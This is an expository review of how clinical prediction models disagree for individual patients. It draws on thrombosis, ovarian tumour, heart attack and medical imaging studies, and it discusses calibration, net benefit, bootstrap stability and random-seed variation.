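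The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise the AUC, which is a poor guide to the size of the penalty because it hardly falls when all the risks shrink towards the average. In *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*, Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of choosing such settings in nine simulated scenarios, with 500 data sets in each. The models generally ranked patients about equally well but differed substantially in calibration. Dunias and colleagues recommend choosing the settings that minimise prediction error in cross-validation. The conflict over patient 195 may therefore come more from how the researchers set the penalty than from real uncertainty about which regression is right.

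### The neural network's results do not add up

Yusufujiang and colleagues also report good calibration for the neural network, but its sensitivity and specificity are inconsistent with this. A sensitivity of 0.82 means that about 206 patients with clots had predicted risks below 2%, and a specificity of 0.75 means that about 3,700 patients without clots did too. About 5% of these roughly 3,900 patients had a clot, which matches the published negative predictive value of 0.95 (the share of patients below the threshold who had no clot). If the model were well calibrated, fewer than 2% would have had a clot, which is at most 78 patients instead of 206.

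This has a direct consequence for net benefit. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model's advantage over treating everyone is

share of patients below the threshold × (*t* − observed risk among them) / (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the decision threshold. The advantage is positive only if the observed risk among the patients left untreated is below the threshold. For ordinary regression that risk was about 1.5%, so the model does slightly better than scanning everyone. For the neural network it was about 5%, so by these figures a hospital would do better to scan every patient than to use the model.

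The paper nevertheless describes the neural network as performing "relatively well" and notes the random forest's more balanced sensitivity and specificity. Balance is the wrong aim at a 2% threshold, which implies accepting up to 49 unnecessary scans to find one clot. Compared with ordinary regression, the neural network would avoid about 2,170 unnecessary scans but miss about 183 more clots, or only about 12 scans avoided for each additional missed clot.

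The calibration plot may hide some of the discrepancy, since an error of three or four percentage points is hard to see on an axis from 0 to 100%. More likely, the neural network's figures come from a higher threshold than 2%. A clot rate of 5% would be unremarkable among patients below a threshold of, say, 15%. The individual predictions also suggest a higher threshold. The neural network and ordinary regression gave almost the same risks to patients 195 and 1142, but the published figures would put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold for more than 2,000 patients. The figures alone can't show which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence that two well-calibrated models disagreed.

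### The patients and the threshold

The researchers appear to have tested the models on the same patients they used to build them. They used cross-validation to choose settings, but then applied each finished model to the whole data set. With so many patients and so few predictors, this probably inflates the regressions' measured performance only a little. It should inflate a random forest's much more, because forests usually fit their training patients very closely, so it is odd that the forest had the lowest AUC. This may be because the forest predicted each patient's risk using only trees grown without that patient.

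Even slight optimism in a model's measured performance matters at this threshold. Ordinary regression gave about 23 patients with clots a predicted risk below 2%. If it had missed eight more, its advantage over scanning everyone would have disappeared. A hospital would need to see the result repeated in new patients before it stopped scanning a quarter of people with suspected thrombosis.

The 2% threshold comes from research on the Wells rule, a short checklist of symptoms and medical history. The data were part of a larger meta-analysis by Geersing, Zuithoff and colleagues (2014), *Exclusion of deep vein thrombosis using the Wells rule*. According to a summary from NEJM, the New England Journal of Medicine, 29% of about 10,000 patients had both a low Wells score and a negative D-dimer test, and 1.2% of them had a clot. The researchers had set 2% as the highest acceptable rate of clots for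 this group as a whole. Yusufujiang and colleagues apply it to each patient's predicted risk, which is stricter because a group can average 1.2% and still include people with risks above 2%. Ordinary regression ruled out 26% of patients, a share similar to the Wells rule's, and slightly more of them had clots.

### Whether to fit several models

Yusufujiang and colleagues prefer developing and validating a single suitable model to routinely building many. They favor choosing the technique based on the clinical setting, the structure of the data, how easily people can interpret the model, and which errors would do the most harm. They used five models only to illustrate how much predictions can vary.

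Their results partly support this advice. Two of the five models were miscalibrated, and a developer can learn little about a patient from disagreement with a miscalibrated model. A developer could have found the most serious problems by checking each model separately, comparing the threshold with the observed risk among patients whose predicted risk fell below it.

But the paper also argues that similar predictions from well-calibrated models increase confidence in them, and a developer with only one model can't check for such agreement. The ordinary regression assumed that each predictor has a separate effect and that the log-odds change linearly with age. The neural network could fit nonlinear effects and interactions between predictors. If the two models give most patients nearly the same risk, the simpler assumptions are probably adequate for these six predictors. Fitting a second, more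 flexible model is an easy way to test this, and the hospital doesn't have to put it into use. Agreement would not show that the six predictors are sufficient, because both models lack any information those predictors leave out.

### Ovarian tumours: six algorithms in new patients

Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, because they evaluated their models on patients whose data had not been used to build them. They trained six algorithms on data from the 5,909 women used to develop ADNEX, with the same nine predictors. They then tested the models on 3,199 women who joined a later study between 2012 and 2015. The algorithms were logistic regression for several outcomes, a ridge version of it, a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before), a neural network and a support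 vector machine. Each model estimated the probability that a tumour was benign and the probability of each of four types of malignancy.

Four of the six models had an AUC of 0.92 for telling benign from malignant tumours, while ridge regression had 0.90 and the support vector machine 0.89. At the usual 10% threshold for referral to a specialist cancer centre, net benefit was 0.33 or 0.34 for every model, compared with 0.31 for referring everyone. But for 29% of the women, the models' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a benign tumour were at least 20 percentage points apart.

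Poor calibration accounts for some of this spread too. The support vector machine had the worst calibration of the six models, and its predictions count towards the 29%. When Ledger and colleagues left out CA125, a blood marker that not all hospitals measure, the support vector machine and the neural network put 30% of women on opposite sides of the referral threshold, the highest figure for any pair. The lowest was 3%, for XGBoost and the neural network with CA125 included. Both ranked patients well, and XGBoost was among the two best-calibrated models, but choosing one over the other would still have changed the referral decision for about 100 of the 3,199 women.

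Two models can have the same net benefit even if one refers far more women than the other. Suppose one model refers 960 women (30% of the total) whom the other does not, and 96 of them have a malignant tumour. The first model finds 96 more malignancies but makes 864 more unnecessary referrals. At a 10% threshold, nine unnecessary referrals cancel out one malignancy found, so the two models have the same net benefit. However, the choice of model determines whether those 96 women see a specialist.

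### Selecting models by performance near the threshold

In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object to choosing models by overall AUC because it treats all decision thresholds as equally relevant. They propose selecting models by average net benefit, or by a "local" AUC, within the range of thresholds clinicians would use. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians in several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. A clinician with a 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations per malignancy treated, and one with a 40% threshold accepts three for every two malignancies treated.

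The local AUC is the weaker of the two proposals. Its established form, the partial AUC, measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve where sensitivity or specificity is acceptably high. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this restriction has no basis in decision theory, because the same minimum sensitivity can correspond to very different risk thresholds in different populations. Like the full AUC, the partial AUC also ignores calibration. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the full AUC with a calibration plot, net benefit and the distribution of predicted risks.

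Calibration at the threshold affects net benefit. In the thrombosis study, ordinary regression has a net benefit of 0.173 and the neural network as published has 0.150, although both have an AUC of 0.84. At a single threshold, however, net benefit doesn't reflect how far a risk is above or below it. Patient 1142's predicted risks of 3% and 36% count the same at a 2% threshold. Averaging net benefit over a range of thresholds reflects more of these differences, because any threshold between 3% and 36% would separate the two predictions.

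The result then depends on the limits of the range. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes a measure that adds up net benefit over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

AUNBC = ∫₀¹ NB(*t*) d*t*

Here NB(*t*) is the net benefit at threshold *t*. The integral gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would use for a dangerous disease, which is what Cabitza and colleagues want to avoid. Restricting it to 5–40% would solve that problem for ovarian tumours, but which model scores highest could still depend on the limits chosen. In Ledger and colleagues' study, the random forest and XGBoost did best at the higher thresholds, so they would tend to score well on an average over the whole range. A hospital that always refers at 10% would gain almost nothing from their better performance at those thresholds. Ledger and colleagues saw no important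 benefit in the machine learning models and favoured logistic regression because it is easier to implement, update and explain.

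## Death after a heart attack: the same method on redrawn samples of patients

The models for thrombosis and ovarian tumours disagreed because the developers used different techniques. A patient's predicted risk can also change when the technique stays the same but the study happens to recruit different patients. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, explain how developers can measure this instability with the data they already have. Their main example is GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, in which 2,851 of 40,830 patients (7%) died within 30 days.

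### Rebuilding the model

Ideally, a developer would recruit many new samples from the same population and build a model from each. Bootstrapping imitates this with the one sample available:

1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from those patients at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
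3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step that led to the original model.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times, then compare each patient's new predictions with the original one.

The third step needs the most care. If the developer originally selected predictors or tuned a penalty by cross-validation, each rebuild has to do the same, or the comparison will miss the variation those choices cause. Riley and Collins accept compromises for choices that are hard to automate, such as picking the shape of a curve for age by eye.

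The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) of a patient is the average distance between the rebuilt models' predictions and the original one:

MAPE = (|*p*₁ − *p*| + |*p*₂ − *p*| + … + |*p*_B − *p*|) / *B*

Here *p* is the original model's prediction for a patient, and *p*₁ to *p*_B are the predictions from the *B* rebuilt models. The word "error" is slightly misleading, because the new predictions are compared with the original one, not with the truth. The classification instability index is the share of rebuilt models whose prediction for the patient falls on the other side of a decision threshold from the original model's.

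Suppose a patient's original risk is 12% and five rebuilt models give 8%, 9%, 13%, 15% and 20%. These differ from the original by 4, 3, 1, 3 and 8 percentage points, so the patient's MAPE is 3.8 points, or 0.038. At a threshold of 10%, two of the five models would change the decision, so the index is 0.4.

### Many patients and few

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Pate and colleagues applied the procedure to a logistic regression with eight predictors, including age, sex and blood pressure. They used a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and can remove a predictor by setting its coefficient to zero. They built the model once from all 40,830 patients and once from a random 500, of whom 35 had died.

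| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| C statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average MAPE | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest MAPE of any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Rebuilt predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% | about 15–25% | about 0–80% |

The 500 models rebuilt from all the patients gave nearly the same predictions. When the models were rebuilt from a sample of 500 patients, the predictions for some people covered most of the risk scale. At a threshold of 10%, some patients whose original predicted risk was 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in a rebuilt model. The model from the small sample had the higher C statistic, so a developer who compared only C statistics would have preferred it.

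The range from 0 to 80% probably includes the most extreme of the rebuilt models. Riley's 2025 paper on the uncertainty of risk estimates repeats the small-sample analysis with 10,000 rebuilt models and reports 95% intervals, which leave out the extremes. One patient with a predicted risk of 24% had an interval from about 8% to 58%, which is still too wide to guide most decisions.

### Why summary measures miss the problem

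When Riley, Pate and colleagues applied the rebuilt small-sample models to the original 500 patients, 95% of the C statistics fell between 0.77 and 0.82. The C statistic compares each of the 35 patients who died with each of the 465 who survived, which makes 16,275 pairs, and each survivor appears in only 35 of them. Changing only one survivor's predicted risk, from 0 to 80%, would move the C statistic by at most 0.002. A rebuilt model changes many predictions at once, but most pairs keep their order, probably because strong predictors such as age largely determine the ranking, as in the English cardiovascular study.

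The average MAPE hides instability for a different reason. Most patients in GUSTO-I had a low risk, so their predictions couldn't fall far. If 450 patients had a MAPE of 0.015 and the other 50 had one of 0.095, the average would be 0.023, the same as in the small sample. Those 50 would probably be patients at higher risk, for whom the prediction matters most. Each patient's MAPE is also an average over the rebuilt models. No patient's MAPE exceeded 0.14, even though some patients' predictions differed from the original by up to 60 percentage points. Riley and Collins therefore advise developers to plot every patient's MAPE against the predicted risk and never to report the average alone.

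### The method matters as well as the sample

Riley and Collins also compared several methods on 752 GUSTO-I patients, 53 of whom had died, using seven predictors.

| Method | Average MAPE |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 0.019 |
| Random forest, trees limited to a depth of three | 0.019 |
| The same forest, with 300 patients held back to recalibrate it | 0.045 |
| Random forest, default settings of the software | 0.047 |

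Holding back patients to correct the forest's calibration more than doubled its instability, mainly because it left only 452 patients to build the forest. With the default settings, patients whose original predicted risk was 10% had predictions ranging from 0 to 50% in the rebuilt forests.

Part of that last result may come from the way the test was done. A redrawn sample contains about 63% of the original patients on average. A forest with deep trees fits its training patients very closely, so a patient who died will tend to get a high risk from forests trained on that patient and a much lower one from the rest. New patients are never in the training sample, so predictions for them may vary less than these figures suggest.

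A model can also be stable but useless. One that gives every GUSTO-I patient the average risk of 7% would hardly change from one sample to the next. Methods that make predictions more stable therefore have to show that they keep their accuracy. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes building bootstrapping into the fitting of a single model, with the aim of getting some of the stability of averaging many models while keeping one model that clinicians can interpret.

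### How rebuilt models differ from a Rashomon set

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that performs within the tolerance on one dataset. Bootstrapping instead repeats one modelling method on redrawn samples and keeps every resulting model, so some may perform too poorly to count as near-optimal. A Rashomon set can also contain good models that the developer's method would never produce from any sample. Riley and Collins state that they are not studying differences between competing modelling strategies.

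A developer can combine the two ideas by testing the rebuilt models on the original patients and keeping those within the tolerance. In the small GUSTO-I sample, the original model had a C statistic of 0.82. A tolerance of 0.05 would keep nearly all the rebuilt models, while a tolerance of 0.01 would exclude every model below 0.81.

The distinction matters most when a study is large. In the earlier example of two clinical signs, suppose the developer had 200,000 patients instead of 200, in the same proportions. Model A, which uses only sign A, would predict almost exactly 40% or 12% in every rebuild, and model B would be just as stable. The two would still give different predictions for half the patients. Conflicts between models that use different information remain even when more data has removed the instability. So do differences between techniques, as in the thrombosis study, if one technique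 is systematically miscalibrated.

### How many patients are enough

Published formulas give the minimum sample size for estimating the average risk precisely and limiting overfitting. For the seven GUSTO-I predictors, that minimum is 752 patients, or about 7.5 deaths per predictor. The sample of 500 patients with eight predictors had about four deaths per predictor.

Meeting the minimum sample size does not make individual predictions stable. Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: the average predicted risk, the distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risks of individuals. The sample size formulas address the first two. In the lasso model built from 752 patients, people with an original predicted risk of 40% had a 95% range of about 20–60%. In a simulation where each person's true risk was known, the minimum was 385 people, but even with 5,000, someone with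 a true risk of 50% could get a prediction about ten percentage points too high or too low.

Newer criteria are meant to ensure precise predictions for individuals. One option in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* is to require an average MAPE below, for example, 0.02. The 752-patient lasso model would pass with 0.019, but a low average can hide unstable predictions for some patients. A developer who is still recruiting can instead recalculate each patient's instability as the sample grows and stop recruiting when it is low enough.

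Another approach uses the effective sample size, which Thomassen and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is the number of patients with identical predictor values whose observed event rate would be as precise as the model's prediction:

effective sample size = *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the prediction

For the patient with a risk of 24% and an interval of 8–58%, this comes to roughly 11 patients. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, suggest that a prediction could be withheld when the number is below 10. That threshold is low, since this patient is just above it despite the wide interval and would still get a prediction.

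In an ordinary regression, the width of an interval on the log-odds scale shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing this patient's interval to about 19–29% would take 25 times as many patients, or 12,500 instead of 500. No developer could recruit that many patients with a rare disease.

### The case for using an unstable model

A model can still benefit a population when its predictions for individuals are unstable. If doctors prescribe statins to everyone with a predicted ten-year risk above 10%, fewer people may have heart attacks overall, even if a model from another sample would have selected a somewhat different group. Instability far from the threshold also does little harm. Riley and Collins give the example of recurrent blood clots in the veins, where clinicians use thresholds between about 3% and 20%, so it hardly matters whether a patient's predicted risk is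 50% or 90%.

Developers can test this argument by calculating the net benefit of every rebuilt model. Riley and Collins did so for a GUSTO-I model built from 300 patients, 21 of whom had died. At thresholds up to 20%, all the rebuilt models had a net benefit above zero, which is the net benefit of treating no one. Between 30% and 50%, some fell below zero. At thresholds below 7%, treating everyone would also have a net benefit above zero in these data, so a model has to do better than treating everyone too.

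Decision theory also supports the argument. If the expected benefit of treatment rises in proportion to risk, the best decision depends only on the average of the plausible risks, however widely they are spread. Riley's paper describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The regression equation gave 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap distribution was 4.7%, so he would decline the biopsy. The change matters little, because near his threshold the two options are about equally good for him. The spread of plausible risks matters more when he could have another test before deciding.

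A model can also benefit the population as a whole while serving one group badly. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with few people in the development data. Riley's paper cites a model by Fanconi and colleagues that predicts acute hospital care after chemotherapy, and its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

### Whether a patient has one true risk

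Barreñada and colleagues argue that patients have no truly individual risk for unstable predictions to be scattered around. A predicted risk describes how often the outcome occurs among people with the same predictor values, and every patient belongs to countless such groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

In the two-sign example, a patient has sign A but not sign B. The event occurs in 40% of patients with sign A, 12% of patients without sign B, and 20% of patients with A but not B. All three figures are correct, and the patient belongs to all three groups. Adding predictors doesn't settle the patient's risk, because a group that matches the patient in every respect contains only that patient, who will either have the event or not.

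Some predictions are still better than others. The 20% figure uses more information than the other two, and in the example the model that used both signs had a higher net benefit. Once a developer has chosen the predictors and the population, the quantity to estimate is also definite. It is the event rate among people in that population with those predictor values. Instability shows how poorly a sample of 500 determines that rate. The rebuilt predictions can still cluster around the wrong value, which is one reason Riley and Collins call their ranges "stability intervals" rather than "confidence intervals".

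Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much the developer's other choices matter. Starting from a logistic regression for ovarian cancer, they combined 33 ways of modelling, six ways of defining or completing the data, and three hospitals as sources of training data. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples of synthetic patients, generated to resemble real ones, and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 women from Leuven. They repeated this with larger samples.

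| Training sample | Average spread, one method | Average spread, all combinations | Minority decisions, one method | Minority decisions, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

The spread is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a woman's predicted risks. "Minority decisions" is the conflict ratio (the share of models in the minority) at the 10% threshold, averaged over the women. Larger samples nearly eliminated the variation within one method but had little effect on the rest of the variation.

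The 59,400 models are not a Rashomon set because their performance varied too much. With 10,000 training patients, their average AUC was 0.93, but individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and using some of them to guide surgery would have done more harm than good. A developer who set a tolerance would exclude the worst models, which would probably reduce the 39-point spread. But every model used the same six predictors. Different predictors would have put the women in different reference classes, which might have widened the spread.

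### What an interval tells a patient

The CRASH calculator for head injuries gives an uncertainty interval with every predicted risk, as Riley's paper recommends. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. IMPACT, another calculator for head injuries, gives no interval. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival. The member thought an interval around that figure might have led to different treatment.

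Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to tell every patient about the interval, because some people find the information distressing or confusing and its importance depends on the person. If the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a 40-year-old might want more tests.

The usual intervals cover only the variation between samples, and the ovarian cancer results from Barreñada and colleagues suggest that this leaves out much of the uncertainty. With 10,000 training patients, such an interval would be about four percentage points wide on average, while the predictions of reasonable and less reasonable alternative models spread over 39 points. A patient who hears only the narrow interval could be more confident than the evidence allows.

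### What developers have to report

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items that every report of a prediction model should cover, none of which mentions stability. Stability appears only in the accompanying *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), under the items on model building and performance. Under this checklist, developers should describe any methods they used to examine stability and report the results, for example how individual predictions varied across bootstrap models. If they give uncertainty intervals, they should explain how they calculated them. Because the stability recommendation applies only to methods they used, developers who never examined stability can still comply. Collins and colleagues intended the guideline to cover reporting, not to prescribe methods.

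Reviewers judge the methods with a companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Two development questions relate to instability: whether the sample size was reasonable, and whether the developers took steps against overfitting. One evaluation question is whether researchers who used resampling repeated all the steps of model building, as the bootstrap procedure requires. None of the questions covers how much individual predictions varied.

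The lasso model built from 752 GUSTO-I patients would do well on both development questions, although its predictions for some patients ranged from 20% to 60%. Riley's paper argues that reviewers should rate a model at high risk of bias if its predictions are very uncertain, especially without good external validation. Reviewers would need bootstrap results to apply that advice, but neither checklist requires developers to produce them.

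## Medical images: neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights

The rebuilt GUSTO-I models disagreed because each came from a different sample of patients. Two neural networks can disagree even when a developer trains them on the same patients with the same settings, because each network starts from different random weights. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the diagnosis a network gives for a medical image.

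The researchers used five sets of images: microscope images of blood cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, and OCT scans, which use light to image the retina. On each set they trained four architectures (ways of arranging a network's layers): ResNet50, EfficientNetB2, ConvNeXt and GC ViT. They trained 50 networks for each combination of image set and architecture, making 1,000, and several hundred more to study the effect of size.

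Every network began with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Only the last layer, which turns image features into a diagnosis, had random starting weights. The 50 networks in a set differed only in the random seed that determined these weights. Training then adjusted all the layers.

### When two error rates count as equal

Lockfisch and colleagues counted two networks as equally good if their error rates could not be distinguished using the test images. They calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for each network, which gives the range of true error rates compatible with the number of errors observed, and treated two networks as tied if their intervals overlapped. They did not fix a tolerance in advance, such as one percentage point.

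This rule is very lenient for breast ultrasound, which has only 156 test images.

| Errors in 156 images | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.6% | 5.5–15.4% |
| 33 | 21.2% | 15.0–28.4% |
| 34 | 21.8% | 15.6–29.1% |

A network with 15 errors ties with one that makes 33, more than twice as many. It takes a 34th error to separate them.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a weak test of whether the error rates differ. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.005 for 15 and 33 errors, so most researchers would conclude that these error rates differ. Even that comparison leaves out useful information, because it ignores the fact that both networks classified the same images.

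Lockfisch and colleagues also applied the McNemar test, which uses the fact that both networks classify the same images. It counts only the images that exactly one network classifies correctly. If the networks are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these. If the weaker network makes the same 15 errors as the stronger one and 18 more, the stronger network is right on all 18 images where they differ, and the p-value is below 0.0001. If they have no errors in common, the stronger network is right on 33 of the 48 images where they differ, and the p-value is about 0.01. In both cases, the test would detect a difference in accuracy.

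The size of the Rashomon set can therefore depend on the choice of statistical test. Among the 50 ConvNeXt networks for abdominal CT, only six of the other 49 (12.2%) were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test set under the McNemar test. This probably overstates the real differences, since the best of 50 networks on any test set leads partly by luck.

Lockfisch and colleagues report that only two networks, both for CT, fell outside their interval-based tolerance. But one ResNet50 for breast ultrasound misclassified 40 of the 156 test images (25.6%). By the same rule, it does not count as tied with a network that makes 15 errors, so it should also have fallen outside the tolerance.

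### Whether any network is best

The paper concludes that standard validation cannot identify a single best network. Overlapping intervals do not establish this, because with few enough test images, the intervals of almost any two networks would overlap, even if one network were better.

To show that two networks are practically equal, a developer would choose the largest difference in error rate that doesn't matter and collect enough images to rule out anything larger. Two typical networks for breast ultrasound disagreed on roughly 10% of images. Ruling out a difference of more than one percentage point between them would take about 3,800 test images, even if both made the same number of errors.

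Other statistical definitions of a tie also let in more models when the test set is small. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, describe one from forecasting research, the Model Confidence Set, which keeps every model whose performance cannot be shown to differ from that of the others. A tolerance based on how many extra errors clinicians would accept does not grow when data are scarce, although a small test set still makes it hard to tell which networks meet it.

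Developers usually keep the network that does best on a validation set, which is separate from the test set. Lockfisch and colleagues have better evidence that this method is unreliable. For every combination of images and architecture, some networks did better than average on the validation images and worse than average on the test images. The network for which the researchers had originally tuned the settings did not stand out on either set.

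Validation on the OCT scans was misleading, because the networks' accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on 10,832 validation images but by three to six points on 1,000 test images. Some extra variation is normal in a smaller set, but the variation on the validation images was also smaller than it would have been if the networks had made their errors independently. The validation images had the same mix of diagnoses as the training data, while the test set had equal numbers of each diagnosis, which may have made differences between the networks more visible.

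Breast ultrasound with ResNet50 was a partial exception, because validation accuracy gave some indication of test accuracy. Some of those networks really were worse, and a developer could have discarded them.

### Measuring agreement among 50 networks

Ambiguity treats an image as conflicting whether one network dissents or 25 do. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore also measured pairwise agreement, the probability that two networks drawn at random from the set give the same diagnosis:

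agreement = sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all diagnoses / (*M*(*M* − 1))

Here *M* is the number of networks and *n* is the number that chose a given diagnosis. If 40 of 50 networks call a tumour benign and 10 call it malignant, agreement is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49), or 0.67.

This raw figure cannot fall to zero. Even if the networks split 25 to 25, two random ones agree 49% of the time. The researchers rescale the measure so that the most even split possible scores 0 and unanimity scores 1:

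rescaled agreement = (agreement − minimum) / (1 − minimum)

The 40-to-10 split then scores 0.36, and a 49-to-1 split scores 0.92. The minimum raw agreement depends on the number of possible diagnoses. With four diagnoses instead of two, the most even split gives a raw agreement of 0.24, and the same 40-to-10 split scores 0.57. The same amount of disagreement can therefore score 0.36 on one task and 0.57 on another, although the rescaling is meant to make tasks comparable.

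### How many images had an unstable diagnosis

At least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others on 1.2% to 50% of test images, depending on the type of image and the architecture. Disagreement was least common on blood cell images and most common on breast ultrasound. The 50% figure is partly due to including networks that were clearly worse than the rest.

The networks conflicted much less than they would have if their errors were independent. The EfficientNetB2 networks for blood cells had an average accuracy of 99.1%. With independent errors, about 36% of images would have received at least one wrong diagnosis from 50 such networks, and therefore a conflict. Only 3.1% of images had a conflict, because most of the errors were on the same few images.

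Poor networks can also make the same predictions as one another. When Lockfisch and colleagues built up the ResNet50 set for breast ultrasound by adding the worst networks first, they initially found fewer conflicts than when they added networks at random, because the worst networks misclassified the same images. Conflicts increased only once the set included better networks that classified some of those images correctly.

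Counting diagnoses ignores how far apart the networks' scores are. An earlier study, *Individual predictions matter* (Zech, Forde and Littman, 2019), examined the scores themselves. Zech and colleagues trained CheXNet, a network for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays, 50 times on the same data. All 50 runs had the same starting weights, and the seed changed only the order of the training images.

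On 22,433 test X-rays, the networks' average AUC for pneumonia was 0.76, and about 95% of the networks had AUCs within a range of 0.023. Scores for individual X-rays varied much more. Averaged over all findings, an X-ray's highest and lowest scores were 43 percentile points apart. One X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile for pneumonia, depending on the network.

As with the polygenic scores, percentiles make the differences look larger than they are in absolute terms. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was only 1.2%, and the predictions for a typical X-ray had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across the 50 runs. Differences this small would rarely matter for a treatment threshold of 10%, but they could matter a good deal if a hospital used the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first.

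Radiologists are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of an abdominal and pelvic CT scan 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. Seed variation alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a human reader. But a hospital can discover a radiologist's inconsistency by asking for a second reading, while rerunning a single trained network normally gives the same answer and so doesn't reveal seed variation.

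### Random seeds compared with new patients

Changing the seed reveals only part of the uncertainty in a prediction. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared it with the effect of drawing new patients. They simulated patients with known risks and trained each model 100 times, either on the same patients with new seeds or on new samples. For people with a true risk of 40–50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned these ranges:

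| Model | Training patients | Same patients, new seeds | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 500 | 0 points | 26 points |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 500 | 14 points | 49 points |
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 5,000 | 0 points | 8 points |
| Logistic regression, random-order fitting | 5,000 | 11 points | 11 points |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 5,000 | 9 points | 15 points |

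All the models had nearly the same accuracy and average loss. Miller and Blume describe the variation from random seeds as comparable to the variation from new data. That is fair for 5,000 patients, where seeds alone produced about 60% of the neural network's spread, but with 500 patients they produced less than a third.

For a given data set and penalty, logistic regression has one best solution, so if the seed changes the predictions of the model fitted in random order by 11 points, the fitting procedure has not reached that solution. A developer can remove this variation by using the standard fitting method, which reaches the best solution every time. A neural network, however, can have many different solutions that fit about equally well, so better fitting alone does not determine which one to use.

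Miller and Blume also used the GUSTO-I data, where neural networks again varied more than logistic regression. The variation was largest for high-risk patients. The treatment threshold was about 7%, so much of this variation did not change the treatment decision.

Lockfisch and colleagues have good practical reasons to prefer new random seeds to bootstrapping for building ensembles. Riley and Collins recommend at least 200 bootstrap models, which takes a lot of computation for image networks, and resampling can leave out some of the few examples of a rare disease. But comparing networks trained on the same images cannot reveal how a diagnosis depends on which patients the study included, so the imaging study probably understates how much diagnoses conflict overall.

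### Whether larger networks agree more

To study the effect of model size, Lockfisch and colleagues compared three versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3, 9.2 and 19.5 million adjustable weights. On OCT scans, the larger versions were more accurate and agreed more often. On breast ultrasound, conflicts became less common from the smallest version to the middle one, then levelled off. On blood cells, the smallest version was already very accurate, and increasing the size changed neither accuracy nor agreement. On abdominal CT, the middle version was the least accurate and agreed slightly less.

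Agreement was therefore more closely related to accuracy than to size. This seems to conflict with the argument in *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) that pursuing accuracy can increase predictive multiplicity.

They divide a model's error into bias, variance and noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs, and variance is how much the runs differ. A model that separates sick from healthy patients with a straight line has high bias if the true boundary is curved, but every run draws nearly the same line. A flexible model can follow the curve, but each run may follow it differently. Using a more flexible model to gain accuracy may therefore increase both the variance and the conflicts between runs.

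More accurate models can disagree with each other more often than less accurate ones. If two straight-line models are both wrong about the same 25% of patients, they never disagree. But if two flexible models are each wrong about 8% of patients, and about different patients, they disagree about 16%.

Black and colleagues also prove that models must become more alike as they approach the best possible predictor, provided the outcomes are more predictable than a coin toss. The imaging results fit this part of the theory. All three EfficientNets were already very flexible, with far more weights than training images, so moving from one to the next added much less flexibility than moving from a linear model to a neural network. In these experiments, larger networks made fewer errors and did not conflict more often.

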